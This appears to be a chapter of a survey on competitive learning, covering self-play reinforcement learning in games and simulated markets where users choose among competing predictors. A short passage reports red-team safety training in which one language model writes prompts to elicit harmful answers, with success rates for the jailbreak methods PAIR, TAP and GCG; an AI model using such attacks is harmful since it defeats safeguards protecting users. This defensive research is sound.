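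In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) dropped even more of AlphaStar's training methods. Generals.io is a simple real-time strategy game on a grid, where players expand their territory under limited visibility and try to capture the enemy general. The agent learned only by playing against its current self, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It used no human games, no league and no rewards for intermediate goals.

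A random player almost never finds the enemy general on a full-sized map, so training began with the two generals 2 to 6 steps apart and gradually moved them to 17 or more. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent finished first in all ten weekly rankings during two months of public play. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

Straka and colleagues deployed a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training, rather than the latest version. After the early stages of training, the averaged network beat the latest version at every checkpoint, by a mean of 65 rating points, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games. The theory of average policies does not apply directly, because averaging parameters is different from averaging policies, but parameter averaging is a practical substitute that takes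 little computation.

Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II, so this result does not prove that AlphaStar could have done without its league or human data. It does make it reasonable to try plain self-play first in a new game, if the modeler can run enough matches. Straka and colleagues call the agent superhuman because of its rankings and its results against people and earlier programs. An agent can have such rankings and results and still be easy to exploit, as KataGo shows.

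### Games between language models

Researchers now also use games to train language models. *SPIRAL* (2025) uses self-play on zero-sum games to encourage reasoning. Another application is safety training, in which one model writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and another learns to resist them.

Such a contest need not be zero-sum. A defender that refuses every request would never give a harmful answer but would be useless, so its developers also have to reward helpful answers to harmless questions. The attacker does not necessarily lose when the defender is helpful.

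*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) tested its defender first on a fixed list of harmful prompts and then against attack methods that adapt to the frozen model. The second test resembles training a new adversary against KataGo. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against versions of Llama, Meta's language model. The attack methods PAIR and TAP produce readable prompts, the kind the defense was mainly designed to stop. Self-RedTeam is an earlier defense.

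| Attack method | Original Llama | Self-RedTeam | New defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 49.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |

The new defender did much better than Self-RedTeam against PAIR and TAP but hardly better against GCG, which still succeeded about a quarter of the time.

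## Simulating a market in which users select among predictors

When users select among predictors, their choices determine which predictor gets each training example, so a simulation has to model the users too. Ginart and colleagues do this with a short procedure that works with almost any learning algorithm.

### The procedure

1. Give each of k predictors its own seed data, a small random sample of labeled users, and train it on them.
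2. Draw a new user at random from the population, with features x and true label y.
3. Have every predictor guess y from x.
4. Let the user select one predictor, with probabilities that depend on which guesses are correct.
5. Add (x, y) to the selected predictor's data. The other predictors get no label.
6. Retrain the selected predictor, either at once or after it has collected a batch of new examples.
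7. Go back to step 2.

The population stays the same, and in the basic version each user appears only once. All predictors use the same learning algorithm, so any differences between them come from chance and from users' choices.

Ginart and colleagues ran the procedure on three public datasets. These were their settings for small neural networks:

| Dataset | What the predictors guess | Seed examples | New examples between retrainings | Rounds |
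|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postures | Which of 5 hand gestures a person is making | 3 | 4 | 4,000 |
| Adult Income | Whether a person has a high income | 3 | 32 | 4,000 |
| FashionMNIST | Which of 10 kinds of clothing a picture shows | 100 | 500 | 10,000 |

The simulations also included nearest-neighbor predictors, which copy the label of the most similar stored example. Retraining one only requires storing the new example. The code is on GitHub as "competing-ai".

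Kwon and colleagues use a version in which predictors can also buy labels. With a budget of zero, it is the same model.

### How users select

Let q_i be 1 if predictor i's guess is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The probability that the user selects predictor i is

P(i) = exp(α·q_i) / Σ_j exp(α·q_j)

This is called a softmax rule. Decentralized Q-learning uses the same formula to choose actions, with 1/τ in place of α.

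Suppose there are three predictors, one of them is correct, and α = 2. The correct predictor has a weight of e², or about 7.39, and the other two have a weight of 1 each. The user therefore selects the correct one with probability 7.39/9.39, or about 0.787, and each of the others with probability of about 0.107. If all three are correct or all three are wrong, the user selects each with probability 1/3.

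The number α is the market's information efficiency. At α = 0, users choose at random, and when α is large, they almost always choose a correct predictor if there is one. A user is e^α times as likely to select a given correct predictor as a given wrong one. If guesses are either right or wrong, users have no favorite predictors, and this ratio is constant, then the softmax formula adds no further assumption. For numerical predictions, a modeler can replace q with the negative of the prediction error, but the formula then restricts how users respond to errors of different sizes.

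At the same α, users choose less accurately when there are more wrong predictors. Kwon and colleagues mostly use 18 predictors. If only one of the 18 is correct, a user with α = 2 picks it just 30% of the time, and α would have to be about 4.1 to bring this back to 79%. This drop in accuracy can be unrealistic if many of the predictors are near-copies, since a real user might treat them as one option.

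*Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose* (Su and Dean, 2024) uses a different rule, in which the user picks any service at random with a fixed probability and otherwise picks the best one for her. If 24% of choices are random, users pick the best of two services 88% of the time, the same as under softmax with α = 2. With 18 services, they still pick the best one 77% of the time. This rule suits a market where some users don't care which service they use. Softmax is a better fit when every extra bad option makes the good one harder to find.

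Su and Dean's rule is also easier to analyze. Each service can help reduce the average error that users experience by learning only from its own users. Under softmax, the right adjustment for a service also depends on its rivals' errors, which it cannot observe.

### Why users need not know the true label

The simulation uses the true label to calculate which predictor the user selects, but it doesn't assume that the user knows the label. Ginart and colleagues point out that users only need some information about which predictors are likely to be correct, and they don't have to see the predictions before choosing.

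For example, a diner might ask a friend with similar tastes which of two restaurant services to use. Suppose that whenever only one service would give her a good recommendation, the friend names that service 88% of the time. If she follows the advice, she chooses each service with the same probability as in the model with α = 2, even though she doesn't know in advance which restaurant she will like.

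This also suggests a way to estimate α from cases in which exactly one of two services was correct. The estimate is the natural logarithm of the number of users who chose the correct service divided by the number who chose the other. If 75% chose correctly, α is ln 3, or about 1.1. The estimate requires both services' predictions and the users' true labels, so a single company usually could not calculate it from its own records.

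### How a predictor gets locked in

Suppose a population has two groups of equal size. Everyone in group 1 has label 0 and everyone in group 2 has label 1. The features show which group a user belongs to, so a predictor with one example from each group could label every user correctly.

Two nearest-neighbor predictors, A and B, each start with one example. A's example is from group 1 and has label 0, so A predicts 0 for everyone. B's is from group 2 and has label 1, so B predicts 1 for everyone. Each is right for half the population.

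If users always choose the correct predictor, group 1 always chooses A and group 2 always chooses B. A collects thousands of examples, all with label 0, and never learns to predict anything else. Both predictors stay at 50% accuracy on the whole population, although every user gets a correct prediction. If A's owner tested it only on A's users, it would appear perfect.

A can escape only if a group-2 user selects it by mistake. With two predictors, each group-2 user does this with probability 1/(1 + e^α). Half of all users are in group 2, so A receives its first group-2 label after an average of 2(1 + e^α) users.

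| α | Chance that a user picks the correct predictor | Average wait for A's first group-2 label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 users |
| 1 | 73% | 7 users |
| 2 | 88% | 17 users |
| 4 | 98% | 111 users |
| 8 | 99.97% | 5,964 users |
| No mistakes | 100% | Forever |

At α = 8, one of the values Ginart and colleagues tested, the average wait before a predictor escapes is longer than their runs on Postures. A simulation can therefore end while a predictor is still locked in, even if that predictor would eventually have escaped.

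In this example, the first group-2 user who mistakenly selects A gets a wrong prediction, but gives A the one example it needs to predict correctly for everyone. The first group-1 user who mistakenly selects B does the same for B. For any finite α, exactly two users get a wrong prediction before both predictors are perfect. At α = 2, both become perfect after about 25 users on average.

The example doesn't depend on A and B starting with different groups. If both start with a data point from group 1, they both predict 0 for everyone, and the first group-2 user has to pick one at random. That predictor then gets everyone right. If users make no mistakes, group 2 never selects the other, whose accuracy stays at 50%.

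### When labels are noisy

If the labels have no noise, users' occasional mistakes eventually give a nearest-neighbor predictor the training examples it lacks. Ginart and colleagues use a different example to show that label noise can make lock-in last despite users' mistakes.

Suppose all users have the same features, but 70% have label 1 and 30% have label 0. The best prediction for everyone is 1. Each predictor guesses whichever label is more common in its data, and one of them happens to start with more 0s than 1s. It predicts 0, while its rival predicts 1.

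At α = 2, a user with label 0 selects the first predictor with probability 0.88, and a user with label 1 selects it with probability 0.12. For each arriving user, the first predictor therefore receives new 0 labels at a rate of 0.3 × 0.88 = 0.264 and new 1 labels at a rate of 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.083. About 76% of its new labels are 0, although only 30% of users have that label, so the new data support the wrong prediction.

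Suppose the rival keeps predicting 1. If the predictor starts with one more 0 than 1 among its labels, the 1s have about a 32% chance of ever catching up. If it starts with five more 0s, the chance is 0.3%. At α = 0, 70% of its new labels would be 1, and it would soon correct itself. In this example, the data start to reinforce the mistake once α is above about 0.85.

### Choosing the seed size, number of predictors and retraining schedule

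A predictor with a small seed sample is more likely to start with no examples from some group. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a predictor with 3 seed examples has none from that group 73% of the time, and one with 30 has none 4% of the time. If the group makes up 1% of the population, even a predictor with 100 examples has none from it 37% of the time. Ginart and colleagues chose seed sizes that made the first predictors only a few percentage points better than guessing, while Kwon and colleagues used 50 to 200 examples. A simulation of an established market should use more seed data than a simulation of new companies.

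Adding predictors gives users more options but leaves less data for each predictor, because the number of users is fixed. In a run of 4,000 rounds, 4 predictors get an average of 1,000 new examples each, and 16 predictors get an average of 250.

The number of predictors also affects how often each one retrains. On FashionMNIST, each network retrains after 500 new examples. With four predictors and 10,000 rounds, a typical predictor retrains five times. With 32 predictors, it would get about 312 new examples and never retrain, so users' choices could not affect its predictions. A modeler who changes the number of predictors should therefore check how often each one retrains. Retraining more often makes the predictors respond sooner but takes more computation. Kwon and colleagues compromise by making one small update after each new label and retraining more fully after every 50 or 150 labels.

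Su and Dean's services do not store their users' data. The selected service makes one small change to its model to reduce its error on the current user, then discards the example. This saves memory and may help protect privacy. It also suits services such as music streaming, which receive continuous feedback.

The amount of past data a predictor uses can determine whether the market settles down. In the lock-in example, if A kept only its latest example, it would lose its data on group 1 as soon as it received an example from group 2. *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (2024) studies users who seek a service that will give them a favorable decision, such as loan approval. Services that retrain only on their current users can oscillate, but retraining that also uses past observations is guaranteed to converge for some error measures.

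### Reputation and loyalty

In the basic model, a user's choice depends on which predictors are correct for her. In a model with reputation, all users see the same scores. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) simulates two firms whose reputation is the average reward from their last 100 users. In most of the experiments, each new user chooses the firm with the higher score.

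A shared score can free a predictor from lock-in. In the two-group example, if A has the higher reputation, users from both groups choose it, so it soon gets a label from group 2. But B may then get no users and learn nothing. Aridor and colleagues call this a "death spiral", in which a firm that falls behind loses users and the data it needs to catch up. Sending a few users to a random firm gives the weaker one a chance to improve.

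A firm that enters the market early has more data and a more established reputation. Aridor and colleagues simulate these advantages separately and find that each helps the firm on its own. A modeler who gives one predictor a head start should therefore decide whether it gets extra seed data, a better initial score, or both.

Users may also stay with a service out of habit. In the model in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026), each user has a favorite platform that never changes. With a fixed probability she uses her favorite, and otherwise she uses the platform with the lowest error for her.

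The effect depends on which users are loyal to which platform. Suppose that in the two-group example, users follow their loyalty 10% of the time and otherwise always choose correctly. If half of each group favors A, then A gets its first group-2 label after an average of 40 users, the same as if 10% of choices were random. If everyone in group 1 favors A and everyone in group 2 favors B, A never gets a group-2 user and the lock-in is permanent, which a modeler who represents habit as random choice could miss. Narang and colleagues call this kind of feedback the "overspecialization trap" and prove that it can leave a platform with arbitrarily high error on the whole population.

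### Missing and delayed feedback

Most diners do not write reviews. If only 10% of users leave feedback, regardless of their outcome, the average wait at α = 2 in the two-group example rises from 17 users to 168.

Lock-in is worse if only satisfied users leave feedback. The users whose feedback could end A's lock-in are those who get a wrong prediction from it. If they never report the error, A never gets a group-2 label, however often users choose it by mistake. The modeler therefore has to decide which users leave feedback, as well as how many.

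A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays a loan, and in the meantime it keeps making the same mistakes. A simulation can represent this delay by waiting a set number of rounds before adding each label to the predictor's data.

Feedback can also be wrong. Kwon and colleagues replace 30% of labels with random ones in both the training and test data. If the random labels are spread evenly across classes, about 15% of labels are wrong in a task with two classes and 27% in a task with ten. A predictor that always gave the original label would score only about 85% or 73%, so differences in accuracy between datasets may partly reflect the number of classes.

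### Users who come back

A model in which each user appears once is reasonable for a rare purchase, but people use music and restaurant services repeatedly. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, model groups of users who gradually shift their time between services. In their main example, the share of a group's time that goes to service j changes in proportion to

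old share × exp(−γ × average error of service j for that group)

Here γ sets how quickly users respond. Suppose γ = 1 and a group splits its time equally between two services, with average errors of 0.2 and 0.4. The better service's share rises to 55% after one round. If the errors stay the same, that share reaches 88% after ten rounds.

This model represents habit more naturally, because a group's current choice depends on its earlier ones. A "group" can also be a type of task, such as creative writing or homework questions, which users take to different chatbots. But each service learns from the exact average error over its current users rather than from a limited sample, so the model leaves out the chance effects that can lock in a predictor with a poor seed sample. Simulating individual users is better for studying small companies with little data.

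### When users learn which recommender to choose

Ginart and colleagues also simulate individual returning users, using collaborative filtering, which recommends items to a user based on how other users have responded to them. This version has no α, because users learn from experience which recommender suits them.

The simulation has 64 users and 12 items, such as restaurants. A hidden table gives the probability that each user will respond well to each item. In each round:

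1. The program picks one user at random.
2. The user selects a recommender. She either tries one at random or chooses the one that has served her best so far.
3. The recommender suggests either a random item or the one it estimates she will like most.
4. The user responds well or not, with the probability in the hidden table.
5. Only the selected recommender sees the response and updates its estimates.

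A user chooses at random with probability n^(−0.3) on her nth turn, which is 100% on her first turn, 50% on her tenth and 25% on her hundredth. Over 200,000 rounds each user gets about 3,125 turns, and by the end she chooses at random about 9% of the time. The recommenders use the same formula, with n counting the recommendations they have made. Users are therefore unselective at first, as at α = 0, and become more selective as they gain experience.

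Each recommender describes every user and every item with four numbers. To estimate how much a user will like an item, it multiplies each of the user's numbers by the item's corresponding number and adds the four products. After each response, it adjusts the numbers for that user and that item to bring the estimate closer to the average response it has seen. It needs only 304 numbers to estimate responses for all 768 combinations of user and item, so it can estimate how a user will respond to items it has never shown her.

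The feedback is more like a reward in Pong than a label, because a user who dislikes a restaurant does not reveal which of the other 11 would have been best. The recommender has to try some of them to find out, and the user may switch to a rival after a bad suggestion.

Users also judge recommenders as if their quality never changed, although the recommenders are learning. Suppose one recommender pleases a user on 30% of her first 50 visits and 60% of her next 50. Its overall record is 45%, so she will usually prefer a rival with a steady 50%, even though the first one is now better. Her random choices give the first one chances to improve its record, but with four recommenders, each one that is not her favorite gets only about 2% of her visits by the end of the run.

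## Measuring how user selection changes predictors and what users receive

A market can have mediocre predictors and well-served users at the same time, because users do not choose predictors at random. Kwon and colleagues therefore measure the predictors and the users' results separately:

- Overall quality is the average accuracy of all the predictors over the whole population, including users who would never choose them.
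- Quality of experience is the average accuracy of the predictor that each user selects.
- Diversity is the amount of disagreement among the predictors.

Diversity is the average, over users, of the entropy of the predictors' guesses. For one user, the entropy is −Σ p_i·ln p_i, where p_i is the share of predictors that guess label i. If 18 predictors all agree, the entropy is 0. If one differs, it is 0.21, and if they split nine to nine, it is 0.69. The maximum is 0.69 for two labels but about 2.3 for ten, so diversity is hard to compare across datasets with different numbers of labels. The formula also doesn't use the true label, so predictors that guess at random score as very diverse.

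### From the share of correct predictors to quality of experience

Let Z be the share of predictors that are correct for a particular user. If N of the M predictors are correct, the softmax rule makes the user select a correct one with probability

N·e^α / (N·e^α + M − N)

Dividing the top and bottom by M replaces N with Z. Averaging over users then gives Kwon and colleagues' formula:

quality of experience = E[ Z·e^α / (Z·e^α + 1 − Z) ]

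Overall quality is E[Z], which equals quality of experience at α = 0. When α is positive, quality of experience is higher, unless the predictors are always right or wrong together.

| Share of predictors correct (Z) | User gets a correct prediction, α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 48% | 71% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 0.75 | 89% | 96% | 99% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

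A user benefits most from the first few correct predictors. At α = 2, raising Z from 0 to 0.25 adds 71 percentage points to a user's chance of a correct prediction, while raising it from 0.75 to 1 adds only 4. For a given overall quality, users therefore do best when Z is the same for everyone, and worst when all the predictors succeed on the same easy-to-predict users and fail on the rest.

### Two specialists against two identical predictors

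Suppose there are two possible labels and two predictors. Each predictor is always right on its own half of the users and right on 20% of the other half. Every user has at least one correct predictor, and 20% have two. Overall quality is 0.60. At α = 2, a user with exactly one correct predictor picks it with probability 0.881, so quality of experience is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.881, or 0.905.

If two identical predictors that are right on 70% of users replace the specialists, each new predictor is more accurate than either specialist. But they fail on the same 30% of users, so choosing between them cannot help, and users get an average accuracy of 0.70.

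| Market at α = 2 | Both right | One right | Neither right | Overall quality | Quality of experience | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.905 | 0.55 |
| Two identical predictors | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Two predictors with independent errors | 49% | 42% | 9% | 0.70 | 0.860 | 0.29 |

The specialists serve users better than the identical predictors whenever α is above about 0.51. But if one specialist closed, quality of experience would fall from 0.905 to 0.60, whereas closing one of the identical predictors would not change it.

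### How selection changes the predictors

In Ginart and colleagues' simulations, four competing predictors had about the same accuracy on each label at α = 0, but their accuracies diverged as α rose. At large α, the four networks on Postures specialized in different hand gestures, three in one gesture each and the fourth in the remaining two, and all did poorly outside their specialties. In a market of eight networks on Adult Income, one became better at predicting men's incomes and another at predicting women's. Users' choices had amplified small chance differences in the seed data, so a company could end up serving one sex worse without intending to.

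Specialization should lower a predictor's accuracy over the whole population, but dividing a fixed number of labels among more predictors also lowers it. To separate the two effects, Ginart and colleagues ran a baseline in which the selected predictor gets the label of a random member of the population instead of the label of the user who chose it. A predictor still gets one label each time it is selected, so the baseline removes only the selection bias.

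Compared with this baseline, population accuracy fell as α rose, regardless of the number of predictors. The loss was largest with an intermediate number of predictors. With many predictors, each gets so few labels that users' choices have little chance to bias it. Logistic regression and the simulated recommenders with returning users showed similar trends. The direction was consistent, but each result averages only five runs.

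### How many predictors serve users best

Ginart and colleagues measure users' experience as the share of predictions that are correct over the entire run, including the early rounds when predictors know little. Kwon and colleagues measure it on new users after the run. The same market can therefore score lower under the first method, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

Under the first method, users always did better when α was higher. When α was near zero, each added predictor lowered quality, because users could not tell which predictor to choose and the data were spread more thinly. Each added predictor raised quality when α was very large, and at values in between, quality could peak at an intermediate number of predictors. On Postures, with 2,000 users, users of nearest-neighbor predictors did best when there were 16 competitors, which received an average of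 125 labels each. With more users, the peak would probably move to a larger number of predictors.

Ginart and colleagues also prove that such a peak exists under certain conditions, by comparing one predictor, two predictors and an unlimited number. Suppose that predictors make independent errors, and that a predictor with all the data is right 90% of the time, each of two that split the data is right 85% of the time, and one with only seed data is right 55% of the time.

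With two predictors, both are right for 72.25% of users and exactly one is right for 25.5%, so quality of experience is

0.7225 + 0.255·e^α / (1 + e^α)

With an unlimited number, almost every predictor has only its seed data, and Z is 0.55 for every user.

| α | One predictor | Two predictors | Unlimited predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.881 | 0.668 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.909 | 0.769 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.900 |
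| 3 | 0.900 | 0.965 | 0.961 |
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.973 | 0.985 |

Two predictors beat both alternatives when α is between about 0.83 and 3.2. In that range, the best number of predictors must be finite and greater than one, but not necessarily two.

Ginart and colleagues use these figures to illustrate their theorem, but they give the range as 0.65 to 1.97. Their formula gives a lower limit of 0.83. Their upper limit of 1.97 is below 3.2 because their proof also requires one predictor to beat an unlimited number of others. The example also doesn't meet the theorem's condition as printed, which allows a loss of only about 1.7 percentage points from splitting the data, while the example has a loss of 5. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the direct calculation is still valid.

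Assuming that predictors' errors are independent makes large markets look better than they are, because some users are hard for every predictor, and adding more predictors that fail on them does not help.

### How strong the theorems are

Ginart and colleagues also prove that competition can permanently raise the predictors' average error over the population. These are worst-case results, meaning that the increase is at least a certain size for at least one population.

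The most informative result covers k predictors that use least-squares regression, when users always select the prediction closest to their own label. In the worst case, the predictors' average squared error is at least 2k/(k + 1) times that of a single predictor without competition.

The proof uses a population in which everyone has the same features but the labels differ. For example, if the labels are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a single predictor learns the mean, 0.5, and its average squared error is 1/12. With two predictors, users with labels below 0.5 eventually choose one and the rest choose the other, and the predictors settle at 0.25 and 0.75. Each then has an average squared error of 1/12 + 1/16 across all users, which is 1.75 times the single predictor's.

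In general, k predictors settle at the centers of k equal slices, and the penalty is 2 − 1/k². The published bound is lower because the proof places the predictors too close to the middle, so the bound is valid but loose.

| Number of predictors k | Published bound, 2k/(k + 1) | Penalty with correct centers, 2 − 1/k² | Users' error relative to a single predictor, 1/k² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
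| 4 | 1.60 | 1.94 | 0.06 |
| 18 | 1.89 | 2.00 | 0.003 |

The error of the predictions that users select (last column) falls steeply in the same market where the predictors' population error nearly doubles. But the users' features are identical, so this drop depends entirely on users having private information about which prediction suits them.

For nearest-neighbor predictors and similar methods, Ginart and colleagues prove that the penalty with perfectly informed users can be infinite. In their example, a lone predictor eventually makes no errors, so any lasting error under competition is infinitely larger. The error itself can still be small, averaging about 0.3% when two competitors each start with 100 seed examples and one user in 100 has the rare label.

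For finite α, the theorem's lower bounds on the increase in error are tiny, but the actual increase can be much larger. In the earlier example with noisy labels, 70% of users have label 1. If two nearest-neighbor predictors start with three seed labels each and α = 2, the theorem guarantees that competition raises the average error by at least about 0.2% of its original value. Directly calculating the chance that one predictor stays stuck on label 0 gives an increase of at least 16%.

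For least squares with any α above zero, the guaranteed increase is below 0.03% even with one seed example. The example in the proof has a much larger penalty, about 2/k, because its labels grow with the number of rounds, which makes users almost perfectly selective even when α is small.

Both finite-α lower bounds shrink as seed data grow, but the nearest-neighbor bound shrinks much faster. Ginart and colleagues therefore suggest that extra seed data may help least squares less than nearest neighbors. Both bounds are loose, however, so comparing them cannot show which method benefits more.

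### When predictors buy labels

If selection makes predictors narrow, a company might pay for labels from users it would not normally attract. Kwon and colleagues simulated this with 18 predictors and 10,000 rounds on seven datasets, repeating each setting 30 times. Ginart and colleagues had also used three of the datasets. The other four were Insurance, Skin-nonskin, and the image collections MNIST and CIFAR10.

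Each predictor could buy up to 0, 100, 200 or 400 labels. It made an offer, such as a discount, when it was unsure of its prediction, which meant less than about 95% sure when there were two possible labels. A user who received any offers accepted one at random, regardless of the predictors' accuracy. If she received none, she selected a predictor by the softmax rule.

| Dataset | α | Measure | No purchases | Up to 200 each | Up to 400 each |
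|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postures | 4 | Overall quality | 0.405 | 0.440 | 0.464 |
| Insurance | 2 | Quality of experience | 0.875 | 0.867 | 0.814 |
| Adult | 4 | Diversity | 0.371 | 0.270 | 0.187 |

Overall quality rose with the budget on all seven datasets, and diversity generally fell. Quality of experience fell in most settings, although on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it rose slightly at α = 1 and fell at α = 4. The main pattern also held with 9 or 12 predictors, with unequal budgets, and when some predictors bought more readily than others.

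The explanation is the same as in the specialists example. Without purchases, some predictors on the Adult dataset gave up accuracy on one label to do well on the other. With a budget of 400, all 18 had similar accuracy on each label. Nearly every predictor was then wrong for more users, so choosing among them helped those users little.

Kwon and colleagues support this with a theorem in which the second of two markets has higher overall quality but lower quality of experience, provided that Z varies enough between users in the second market. The printed condition omits a constant that the proof requires, and without it the theorem is false. For example, suppose five of ten predictors are right for every user in the first market, and six of ten in the second. Z doesn't vary in either market, so the printed condition holds, yet the second market is better on both measures.

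Buying changed which predictors received labels but not the total number, since each round produced one label either way. With a budget of 400 each, the predictors could buy from 7,200 of the 10,000 users, all of whom chose without regard to accuracy. With 30% of the labels randomized, a well-calibrated predictor could rarely be 95% sure of a guess between two classes, so it would make offers to almost every user until its budget ran out. The purchases may have had much the same effect as a long period at α = 0. If so, the predictors improved mainly because their labels were less biased, and less because they chose carefully which labels to buy.

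The randomized labels also affect how to interpret the Insurance result. Without purchases, users got correct predictions 87.5% of the time, more than the roughly 85% that a perfect predictor of the original labels would score. This happened because users selected according to the randomized label, and a varied set of predictors often included one that happened to match it. The benefit of variety is real if the random labels represent personal tastes that users know about. If they represent recording errors, part of that benefit is artificial, and so is part of the loss from purchases.

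Kwon and colleagues turned off buying when they measured quality of experience. Their results therefore describe the predictors that resulted from earlier purchases, and leave out both the discounts users received and any poor predictions users accepted in return.

### Findings from other models

Specialization also appears with other learning and selection rules. Narang and colleagues tested five predictors of employment on census data from Alabama, with users who followed a fixed favorite predictor 70% of the time. One predictor reached about 60% accuracy over the population, about 18 percentage points below a model trained on everyone's data. The same pattern appeared with small neural networks. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) reports specialization among learners that compete while choosing between prediction methods. In that model, specialization disappears as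 one set of conditions comes to dominate the environment.

Overall quality and the quality users experience can differ even when predictors don't learn from users. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies platforms that choose from a fixed pool of models to attract users. In one example, two equally large groups of users rate the first model 0.90 and 0.35, respectively, and the second 0.85 and 0.80. When one platform offers each model, each group uses its favorite, and users get an average of 0.85. The average quality of the two platforms over all users is only 0.725. When a third model becomes available, both platforms adopt it. Their average quality rises to 0.84, but the average users get falls slightly, from 0.85 to 0.84.

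*A Market for Accuracy* (2025) likewise finds that users' welfare can rise and then fall under competition, and that less flexible models can serve them better. In its tests on criminal-justice data, welfare reached its maximum early with linear models but leveled off below the maximum with decision trees.

Dean and colleagues reach a more favorable view of specialization. In their model, each group of users ends up with a single service at every stable outcome. Under mild assumptions, one of these outcomes has the lowest possible total error for users, though a market may settle at a worse one. They measure each service's error only on its own users, so the total doesn't include how badly it would do on everyone else's. This is compatible with Narang and colleagues' result, which concerns accuracy over the whole population.

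Neither accuracy measure is enough to predict market share. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten users who chose among language models based on their past experience. Qwen3 scored best on the 500 test questions. It received 58% of queries in the second half of the simulation when it was available from the start, but only 36% when it entered at the halfway point. The same seven models were competing during that half in both cases. With only ten users the exact shares mean little, but the models did not learn, so the difference must come from users' histories and chance.

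Whether making predictors more alike harms users depends on whether users can tell which predictor suits them, or only which is best on average. This difference explains an apparent conflict between the data-purchase experiment and a result on data sharing. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) proves that firms' combined sales are highest when all of them share all their data, which also makes their models equally good. In the paper's model, every firm's data come from the same population, and users choose by each firm's average accuracy, without knowing which firm is right for them. If users chose this way between the two specialists, the specialists would look equally good, users would split evenly between them, and quality of experience would be 0.60 instead of 0.905. Replacing the specialists with two identical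 predictors at 0.70 would then help users.

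## Deciding which of the two models fits a competition

Zero-sum Markov games and markets with user selection rest on different assumptions about what the competitors observe and what they are trying to achieve. Six questions help a modeler check which assumptions hold:

1. What does each learner see before acting? If everyone sees the full state, Shapley's method and most learning guarantees can apply. If some of it stays hidden, the game is partially observed and much harder to solve.
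2. What does it see afterwards? It may learn what its own action earned, what every action would have earned, the right answer, or nothing.
3. Who updates? Sometimes every learner changes after each round, and sometimes only one does.
4. Do the rewards sum to a constant? With two players, a constant sum gives the strong theory of zero-sum games. Otherwise the game is general-sum, and most of that theory fails.
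5. Do the learners optimize for winning, which in a market means being selected? If they follow a fixed training rule instead, a simulation can show where the rule leads, without anyone solving a game.
6. Whose welfare counts? If the outcome matters to customers or users as well as to the competitors, the modeler has to measure their results separately.

| Question | Pong | StarCraft II | Predictor market |
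|---|---|---|---|
| What does each learner see before acting? | The whole screen, which both players share | Its own units and the enemy units near them | The user's features and its own data, but not its rivals' data |
| What does it see afterwards? | The next screen and its own reward | Its next view of the map, and the result when the match ends | The user's true label if selected, otherwise no label |
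| Who updates? | Both networks | The agent in training, whose opponent may be a frozen copy | Only the selected predictor |
| Do rewards sum to a constant? | Yes, under the usual scoring | Yes for match results, no for the extra training rewards | Yes if the reward is being selected, no if it is accuracy |
| Do learners optimize for winning? | Yes | Mostly, but also for staying close to human play | No, they fit the labels they receive |
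| Whose welfare counts? | The players' | The players' | The users' as well as the predictors' |

Pong matches the standard zero-sum model in every row. StarCraft II differs in several rows but is still a Markov game, because Markov games can have hidden information and training methods can add rewards that are not part of the match. The predictor market differs most in what learners see afterwards and what they optimize.

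### Does information really separate the two models?

Kwon and colleagues distinguish their market from multi-agent reinforcement learning by who receives information. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, they write, agents "may observe different statuses and rewards, but all agents receive information" and use it to update their policies. In their market, only the selected predictor obtains the label and updates itself. Predictors can also buy data, which they say the reinforcement learning literature has not considered.

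Agents in a Markov game can have private observations and rewards, so whether information is shared or private cannot distinguish the two models. Zhang and colleagues point out that a self-interested agent can rarely see its opponents' rewards or policies, and at most sees their actions.

A Markov game can include agents that do not update. AlphaStar's main agents, for example, played at least half of their training matches against frozen copies, and the game was the same as when both sides were learning.

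In the market, every predictor sees each user's features before guessing, so even unselected predictors receive some information. Ginart and colleagues suggest a variant in which unselected predictors keep those features for semi-supervised learning, which combines labeled and unlabeled examples.

When a predictor gets no label, the user has chosen another predictor, which is evidence against its guess. Suppose two predictors are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, and α = 2. If the user chooses the other predictor, the chance that the first predictor's guess was right falls from 60% to 42%. If there are only two possible labels, the one it did not guess is then more likely to be correct. The training rule in the original simulations does not use this evidence, but a different rule could.

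A Markov game can include an offer to buy data as one of the actions and each predictor's remaining budget as part of the state, so buying data does not distinguish the two models either.

What survives is narrower: in the market, a rival's accuracy affects whether a predictor gets a labeled example at all. For two predictors, the effect has a simple formula. Suppose A is right for a fraction a of users and B is right for a fraction b. Let s be the chance that a user picks the correct predictor when only one is correct, so s = e^α/(1 + e^α). Then A's share of users, and therefore of labels, is

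1/2 + (s − 1/2)·(a − b)

Users for whom both predictors are right, or both wrong, split evenly between them. Any difference in the predictors' shares of users therefore comes from those for whom only one is right. The fraction for whom only A is right minus the fraction for whom only B is right is always a − b, so the formula holds even if the predictors tend to fail on the same users.

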